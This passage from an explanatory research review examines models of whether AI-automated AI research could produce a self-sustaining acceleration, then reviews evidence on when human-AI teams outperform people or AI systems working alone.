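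| Growth in algorithmic efficiency a year | Implied *r* | Research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the figure is tenfold, as Epoch AI's review guesses for all stages of training, an effect of 9 per cent a point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would raise that threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because nobody outside the company knows how much it spends on these tools.

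They also describe a way to estimate *s* from spending. If developers divide their budgets efficiently, *s* equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the same one. Developers do not publish that share, but older data suggest that one index point of capability is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more computation for running the models. To reach the threshold of 0.15, developers would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers if the higher value is right, and practically all of them if the lower value is right.

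Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill work at METR, which assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI. In a note on the paper, they call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Computation for experiments

Researchers have to test most ideas about machine learning by training models. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for results. They could partly compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

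The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Here it is the percentage by which a firm increases computation per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computation. If it is above 1, labour and computation are substitutes, and more labour can keep research growing even if computation is fixed. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of computation eventually becomes a bottleneck.

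Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means once AI systems can fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires *r* to be above 1, as before. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the threshold for *r* depends on how much of the research effort comes from computation. If half of it does, *r* must be above 2. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion can happen only if research gets easier as algorithms improve. They consider this unlikely, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

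Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and computation strong substitutes.

However, useful experiments may have to get larger as the best models do. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing the amount of computation with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity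 of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90 per cent of research and development computation and final training runs only 10 per cent. Both estimates could be biased if the true ratio changed over time, though a wrong ratio would not matter if the true one stayed constant. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

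Tom Davidson had already replied to an earlier version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a similar dependence of each input on the other would soon stop an acceleration in AI. Davidson calculated how fast research could go with unlimited labour and today's computing power, using a standard economic formula that weights the two equally.

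| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of research compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |

Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, because an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could improve every part of the system, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He also argues that manufacturing is a poor guide. Studies of factories usually compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median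 one.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so AI researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. This helps less if only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are useful. But Davidson notes that the world's capacity for those experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, and that algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero, but it doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, since the number of researchers grew greatly over the same period.

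Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that computation would probably not hold back an explosion in its early stages. By the same formula, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed research up 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only about 10-fold at 0.83. He estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training computation within a year without more hardware, though he calls the analysis a rough research note.

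### Training computation and partial improvements

Algorithms whose benefits depend on scale could create another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training computation *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithmic quality *A*. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until developers have more computation. Even the best algorithm an AI researcher could invent would face this limit. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a strict limit, and researchers who knew that computation was fixed could look for methods that work well with less computation.

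Training the largest models also takes months, and an AI system cannot use an improvement to its own training until the next run has finished. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of the gains in efficiency to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could train a model with ten times as much effective computation in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

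AI systems may also be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Suppose training has two necessary parts, with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂. The computation each part needs is the inverse of its efficiency, and the two amounts add up, so overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If both parts start with an efficiency of 2, overall efficiency is 1. The table shows what happens if AI systems improve only the second part.

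| Efficiency of the second part | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 200 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

If two parts of a system each use half of the computation, making one part 100 times as efficient does not quite double overall efficiency, because the other part then uses almost all of the computation. Progress speeds up at first and then stalls unless AI systems learn to improve the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

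Uneven abilities in the models could cause a similar problem. AI systems might become extremely good at improving algorithms but remain limited at work for which there is little training data. Progress in algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without a matching acceleration in the abilities that matter to the wider economy.

### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson consider an explosion at least fairly likely once AI systems can do all of the research. Their case relies mainly on estimates of *r*, starting with those by Erdil and colleagues, particularly the median of 1.4 for computer vision. They also roughly calculate *r* for algorithms in general. The median algorithm family that Sherry and Thompson studied improved by 28 per cent a year on very large problems, while computing jobs and degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an *r* of about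 4. But most programmers don't do research on algorithms, so growth in programming jobs is a poor measure of research effort.

They then adjust these figures upwards. Counting improvements in post-training and in the speed of finished models, as well as in initial training, might double *r*. New abilities that don't show up in measures of efficiency might double it again. Their best guess of *r* for current AI software is about 1 to 4. They reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the stock of hardware is fixed, since growing computation probably contributed to past progress. Both the upward and downward adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values well below the threshold of 1.

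Eth and Davidson also expect AI systems to provide an enormous amount of labour. The chips needed to train one of the best models can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach millions within a few years. But the first systems able to replace human researchers may be slow and expensive. If they need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson guess that the efficiency of AI software, which doubles about every six months, would at first double every one or two months.

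Eth and Davidson's *r* is close to the value that Cunningham and colleagues use. They differ mainly in how strongly research effort responds to gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson describe a future in which AI systems do all the research and effort doubles whenever efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the response today is only about half as strong. This suggests that AI systems have not yet reached the point where Eth and Davidson's prediction begins, so today's weak feedback is not evidence against it.

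In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what would follow full automation, using a range of values for the initial speed-up, for *r* and for how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in under one year at about 20 per cent. They based their estimate of the limits on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. One of the two later agreed with critics that their range for how far software can improve was much too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

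The calculations so far have held hardware constant, but more capable AI can also bring in money for chips and data. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general condition for several feedback loops that reinforce one another, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In their version, the contributions of the research and spending loops must add up to more than 1. If the research loop contributes a little under 0.6, spending must contribute a little over 0.4. With the same value of 6.5 for the effect of computation, the required increase in money for chips would be at most about 7 per cent per index point.

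This seems out of reach for whole economies at the moment. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by only 0.8 per cent over the next three. This is more realistic for a single AI company, whose revenue can grow much faster than the economy. But building factories, power stations and data centres takes time, so an acceleration that depends on spending would probably be slower than one driven by software alone.

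### Whether progress accelerated in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not yet show an acceleration caused by AI systems doing research. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, but that change came before Anthropic released Claude Code, so AI agents are unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 show a steady rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Using the estimate of 6.5, ordinary growth in training computation (four- to fivefold a year) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold a year) would add 16 to 18 points a year. These inputs are uncertain, but they can account for the whole rise without accelerating feedback.

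Results from the AI companies are similar. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, although it rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

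There are also signs that the feedback is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which models and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. In August 2025, experts put the chance that growth in effective computation would triple by 2029 at 20 per cent, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. That could happen without a self-sustaining acceleration, because each round of progress might still take longer than the last.

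The pace of progress alone does not show whether the feedback is above or below the threshold. In Burtsev's model, an AI system that has only just crossed the threshold improves slowly at first, so its progress looks normal. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold if developers keep adding staff and chips. To tell the difference, researchers would need to measure how much each new model speeds up the development of the next. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials of the productivity gained from more capable models, and ask AI companies to publish what they spend on human researchers, experiments and AI labour.

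## When adding a person to a machine improves the result

However quickly AI systems improve, a person can still help a machine that is more accurate than they are, provided the two make different mistakes. A team can average the two judgements, choose between them case by case, or divide the work. In the examples below, the team uses the same AI system that would work alone, except where researchers adapt it to suit the team.

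### Averaging two judgements

Suppose a surveyor and a computer program both estimate house prices. Both are unbiased, which means that their errors cancel out over many houses. The typical size of the error (the standard deviation) is *p* for the person and *m* for the machine. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The team gives the person's estimate a weight of *w* and the machine's a weight of 1 − *w*. The variance of the team's estimate, which is its average squared error, is then

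*V* = *w*²*p*² + (1 − *w*)²*m*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*pm*

The best weight follows in three steps.

1. If *w* is zero, the team simply uses the machine's estimate, and the variance is *m*².
2. A very small weight on the person changes the variance by about 2*w*(ρ*pm* − *m*²). This is a reduction only if ρ is below *m*/*p*, the machine's error size divided by the person's.
3. The variance is lowest where its slope is zero, at *w* = (*m*² − ρ*pm*) / (*m*² + *p*² − 2ρ*pm*).

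The economists Bates and Granger published this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues state the general condition in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both forecasts get positive weight only if the correlation is below the smaller error size divided by the larger. A person who is worse than the machine on average can therefore still improve the result. The table shows how much a person with an error size of 2 can contribute.

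| Machine's error size | Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Reduction in the machine's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 26% | 41% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% (from 1 to 0.80) |
| 1 | 0.3 | 11% | 4% |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | none | none |

When the machine's error halves, the threshold *m*/*p* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so a person whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the machine's no longer gets a positive weight. If the errors are uncorrelated, adding the person always improves the result, but each further halving of the machine's error cuts the percentage gain to about a quarter of its previous value.

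A person and a machine tend to make correlated errors when they rely on the same information. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 50 years of research and concluded that combining forecasts is unlikely to help much if they use highly overlapping information. An example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how valuable separate information can be. In the example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83 per cent. The second flag would add almost nothing if the doctor and the system had misread the same X-ray in the same way.

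Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, was 0.22 for predictions of survey experiment results and 0.96 for questions about future events. The second figure is weak evidence of shared mistakes in reasoning, because a surprising outcome makes both forecasts wrong in the same direction. The human forecasts also look odd, since their average squared error was 0.51, about twice what people would get by answering "50 per cent" every time.

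For the survey experiments, Byun and Wilder also told the model to reason as a contrarian. This made its own predictions worse, but the correlation fell to −0.34, and the combination's advantage over the people's recalibrated predictions rose from about 3 to 6 per cent. None of their other instructions produced a negative correlation.

Finding the best weight is difficult in practice. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages usually do at least as well as weights that should be better in theory. Claeskens and colleagues explain that estimating weights from limited data introduces errors, which increase the variance of the combined forecast. But a simple average works poorly when one forecaster is much better than the other. If the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the person's have a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated, the average has a variance of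 1.25, compared with 1 for the machine alone.

The formula used by Claeskens and colleagues also shows how precisely the weight must be estimated. If the estimate is right on average and independent of the forecasts, the team does better than the machine only when the estimate's typical error is smaller than the best weight. In the example, that error must be below 0.20 at first, and below 0.06 once the machine's error has halved. As machines improve, the person's contribution gets smaller and harder to use correctly.

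### Choosing between them case by case

A fixed average does not account for the person being better in some cases and the machine in others. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) gives an example in which the person's average loss, a measure of error, is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50, but combining them with weights that vary by type of case reduces the loss to 0.45. The team can also give all the weight to one of them in each case. Suppose a doctor and a machine each judge whether 100 scans show a fracture, with these invented results.

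| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 74 | 6 |
| Doctor wrong | 16 | 4 |

The machine alone gets 90 of 100 scans right and the doctor alone gets 80. Someone who always chose correctly between them would get 96, because both are wrong on only four scans. But the doctor is right in only 6 of the 22 disagreements, so tossing a coin to settle each one would give 85 correct answers on average. The pair can beat the machine alone only if the doctor overrules it selectively.

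Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into a general condition. If the team never changes an answer on which the person and the machine agree, synergy requires two things:

- when the team follows the person against the machine, the person is right more than half the time;
- when the team follows the machine against the person, the machine is right more than half the time.

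If the machine is more accurate than the person overall, a team that outperforms the machine also outperforms the person. The person can be wrong in most disagreements with the machine and still improve the team's results, as long as they recognise the exceptions. Researchers call these exceptions "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction for this week.

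The AI system can also choose which cases go to a person. In *learning to defer*, developers train a classifier to give answers and a "rejector" to decide whether to pass a case to an expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the best rule is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the classifier has an 80 per cent chance of being right about a scan and the expert has an 85 per cent chance, the expert should take it. Asking an expert takes time and money, so developers can subtract an equivalent amount from the expert's chance of being right. If that amount is 10 percentage points, the expert's figure falls to 75 per cent and the classifier should keep the scan.

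The expert may know something that isn't in the data, such as how a patient looked in the consulting room. This is a good reason to ask the expert, but it also makes it harder to decide when to ask, because the rejector has to predict when such knowledge will help without having access to it. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) suggests that people could make all the decisions at first. The classifier would learn from those decisions and gradually take over, until people handled only the cases it passed on.

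Mozannar and Sontag also found a problem with training a classifier on its own and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the expert's. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on all the cases compromises between the groups and does badly on both. If developers train the classifier and rejector together, the classifier can specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. The best classifier for the team is then worse on its own, like Byun and Wilder's contrarian model. A more powerful classifier could learn both groups, which would remove this reason for deferring, but the expert might still have information the classifier lacks.

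Whoever chooses between a person's answer and a machine's needs some way to tell when the machine is wrong, and the machine's stated confidence may not provide one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI agents built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the players and agents disagreed, using the agents' confidence to pick the right answer worked little better than chance.

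People can sometimes learn where a machine is weak. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had online workers practise on examples chosen to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of a question-answering AI system. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples then did better with the system's help.

### Dividing the work

In many jobs, a mistake at any step ruins the result. Suppose a job has ten such steps and the mistakes are independent. The machine succeeds 99 per cent of the time on nine steps but only 60 per cent on the tenth, so its chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99⁹ × 0.60, or 55 per cent. If a person does the tenth step with a 95 per cent success rate, the chance rises to 87 per cent.

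A person who succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time would, working alone, complete the whole job only 60 per cent of the time. The team therefore does far better than either alone, even though the person is worse than the machine at nine of the ten steps. Improving the machine on those nine steps would achieve much less, because even if it never made a mistake on them, it would still finish only 60 per cent of jobs correctly without help.

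The person's advantage can disappear quickly if the machine improves at the weak step. At 95 per cent, the person no longer makes a difference. At 99 per cent, the machine alone finishes 90 per cent of jobs correctly, so giving the step to the person lowers the success rate to 87. The pace of improvement on the machine's weakest step matters much more to the team's future than its average rate of improvement. (The same is true of whole industries that have weak links.)

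Dividing the work saves anyone from having to judge each answer as it arrives, but someone still has to know in advance which step is weak. The calculation also assumes that nothing goes wrong when the work changes hands. If the person does a step in the middle of the job, there are two handovers. If each one loses vital information 5 per cent of the time, the team's success rate falls from 87 to 78 per cent.

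### Why real teams fall short

People often don't use a machine's advice as well as these calculations assume. They may accept its answer when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject it when it is right (*under-reliance*). The same team can make both mistakes, so telling people to change how much they trust the machine may only replace one kind of mistake with the other.

Campagner and colleagues analysed data from a study of knee scans that recorded each radiologist's first answer, the advice of a simulated AI system, and the radiologist's final answer. In 284 cases, the system was right and the radiologist's first answer was wrong. The radiologists kept their wrong answer in 238 of these. In the 223 cases where the radiologist was right at first and the system was wrong, they switched to the system's answer 21 times. When radiologists disagreed with the system and kept their own answer,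 they were right 46 per cent of the time, so they would have been right more often in those cases if they had accepted the system's answer.

The study is one of four collected by Campagner and colleagues in which the AI system alone did better than people with its advice. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a very accurate system discourages people from correcting its errors. But by their own counts, people in all four studies rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice that contradicted them, which suggests that they did worse because they overruled the system too readily.

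People can also make errors by counting the same evidence twice. If a doctor and an AI system have both seen the same test result, the doctor may treat the system's agreement as independent confirmation. Amin and colleagues modelled a person who always makes this mistake. In their model, the benefit of the system's advice is the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. How the best arrangement changes as the AI improves depends on how much of its information the person already has.

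| Overlap in information | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Team, then AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then team, then AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then AI alone |

In this model, the AI system eventually does better alone because people keep misusing its advice, even though they still have information it lacks. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap between their information and the system's would never do worse with the advice than without it, and would still improve the results of a very good system. The prediction therefore depends on people failing to learn to make this correction. It also assumes that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, which may not hold if AI systems gain access to new kinds of data.

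Agreement from an AI agent also misled the quiz players. Each team gave its own answer before it saw the answers of two AI agents. Gor and colleagues found that, overall, the teams missed only 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of cases. But when one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

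The teams were also slow to change how much they relied on AI. In another part of the game, the agents could answer without permission, and a team could silence an agent that kept losing it points. In hindsight, 73 per cent of the decisions to silence an agent came too late. Silencing agents still benefited eight of the nine teams, which gained 79 per cent of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight.

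To learn when a machine is unreliable, people have to find out whether its answers were right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined 74 studies collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants saw the AI system's explanations without learning the correct answers, teams tended to do worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and correct answers, teams tended to do better, though that estimate was uncertain. None of the studies varied this feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

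Even a careful checker takes time and makes mistakes. Suppose a machine writes 1,000 reports and a person spends five minutes checking each one, noticing 80 per cent of the faulty reports but introducing errors into 1 per cent of the correct ones.

| Faulty reports | What the reader checks | Faults corrected | Faults added | Faults left | Reader's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All 1,000 | 80 | 9 | 29 | 83 hours |
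| 10 | All 1,000 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 83 hours |
| 10 | 100 suspicious reports, including 8 faulty ones | 6 | 1 | 5 | 8 hours |

The human reader who checks the machine's reports is very useful when one in ten is faulty. When only one in a hundred is faulty, the same reader does slightly more harm than good, and every report still has to wait for a check. If the machine can flag suspicious reports and the reader checks only those, the reader can halve the number of faults in a tenth of the time it takes to check them all.

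## Experiments that compare people, AI systems and teams

An experiment that tests for synergy needs three arms. Typically, one group of participants sorts a set of images unaided, a second group sorts the same images with an AI system's suggestions, and the researchers run the system alone on those images.

Experiments may measure performance differently, for example by counting correct answers or grading essays. To combine their results, reviewers convert each comparison to *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. If people score 60 on average without AI and 65 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average person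 with AI does better than about 69 per cent of people without it.

The scale does not measure how much a gain matters in practice. On a test with a standard deviation of 2, a one-point gain also gives a *g* of 0.5.

For synergy, *g* compares the team with either people alone or the AI system alone, whichever did better in that experiment. This slightly understates synergy, because even when people and the AI system are equally good, chance will usually put one of them ahead, and the team is compared with that better result.

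### Gains over people, losses against the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers for their 2024 review and kept 74, which yielded 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, compared people alone, AI systems alone and teams of both. In measured performance, teams did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI system did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

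| Comparisons included | Team against the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Work divided in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

The largest difference was between tasks that people did better than the AI and tasks that the AI did better. The hotel-review researchers also had people identify birds in photographs, using the same interface and an AI system that was again right 73 per cent of the time. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people with the system 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible but unproven.

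If teams generally gain when the person is stronger and lose when the AI is, better AI will turn gains into losses as it becomes stronger at more tasks. The overall average of −0.23 is roughly what we would expect if the AI were stronger in 70 per cent of comparisons. At 90 per cent, with the same average gain and loss in each group, it would be about −0.44. The average gain and loss could also change, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems reviewed a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, and a different arrangement might suit a stronger AI better.

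When the AI was better than people working alone, people using it still outperformed people without it by a *g* of 0.74. This closed a little over half of the gap between people alone and the AI.

Teams also did better at creation tasks, where participants produce open-ended work such as a text or an image, than at decision tasks, where they choose from fixed options. Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their average could easily be zero, so the evidence that teams did better at creation than at decisions is stronger than the evidence that creation tasks produce synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

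Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average. The results also varied widely, and almost 98 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments used fairly simple systems that predate today's leading language models.

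### The 2026 update on generative AI

Vaccaro and colleagues largely answered that objection in 2026 with an update that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The update shares almost no studies with the earlier review.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team against people alone (*g*) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
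| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Team against the better of the two alone (*g*) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The larger loss is not good evidence that teams have got worse. The new interval, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps heavily with the old one. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI system alone, and those 54 may be unusual. Leaving out eight with extreme results reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

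The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern often appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard check for missing studies found none.

Both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging, since the earlier review had only three experiments of this kind. But the result for synergy (*p* = 0.031) is weak evidence, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. On average, one in 20 tests of features that make no difference would give *p* < 0.05 by chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways that help the team.

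In the new studies, AI alone clearly outperformed people at decision tasks and performed about as well as they did at creation tasks. The earlier difference between decision and creation tasks may therefore partly reflect whether AI or people performed better alone. Workers recruited online for small paid tasks gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may understate how much AI can help professionals.

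AI agents carried out almost the whole review. They followed citations to 15,495 records, selected 2,403 based on their abstracts, read the papers they could obtain and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. At each stage, Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model's decisions matched the agents' on 90 per cent of the abstracts and 83 per cent of the full papers. The disagreements on full papers arose because the model could not obtain the text. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

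This is reassuring but doesn't establish that the data are accurate. Finding no errors in thirty papers is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten, and different models may make the same mistakes. The review could also miss papers that the agents couldn't find in readable form. It excludes preprints, and peer review takes time, so many of its results probably concern outdated models.

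### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger and colleagues found that a typical participant in the studies from the 2024 review worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out the correct answers.

Their re-analysis gives the following estimates of synergy.

| What participants saw | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% interval |
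|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No correct answers | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations and correct answers | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations only | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The clearest result is the loss when people saw explanations without the correct answers. This loss may occur because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The gain from showing both explanations and correct answers is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, showing people the correct answers made no clear difference.

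These figures could understate the benefit of feedback, because most studies reported only average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants had learned anything. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had results for individual cases, participants with useful information about the AI's performance learned to agree more often with an AI that was better than they were. Agreeing more often can raise a team to the AI's level, but to exceed it, people also have to learn where the AI goes wrong.

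Many jobs also lack the quick, accurate feedback that an experiment can provide. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

### A quiz that the teams won

Teams had better conditions in the quiz tournaments run by Gor and colleagues. Before each round, they chose two AI agents from a pool of systems with uninformative nicknames, and over several rounds they could see which agents answered correctly. The table covers the questions that teams discussed before giving a final answer.

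| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| Answer of one of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two agents' answers, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The third row shows the best score possible by choosing between the two agents. The teams beat it by about four percentage points, so the players must have contributed knowledge of their own. At least one player or agent was initially right on 81.2 per cent of questions. The final figure is slightly higher because teams sometimes worked out an answer that nobody had given at first.

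Teams also improved with practice, cutting their error rate from 28 to 18 per cent over the tournament. When the agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers.

This is a clear case of a team outperforming its own members, but the conditions favoured teamwork. The question writers looked for questions that were hard for both people and AI, and on which each could make up for the other's weaknesses. The comparison with a randomly picked agent also favours the teams, because the agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 per cent and the best one alone might have come close to the teams' score. The players also had a second discussion before the final answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra thought.

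### Doctors with AI advice

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on experts, because researchers can give qualified doctors realistic cases and grade the results. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professional radiologists did better with an AI system's predictions and with contextual information about the patient that the system did not have. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not.

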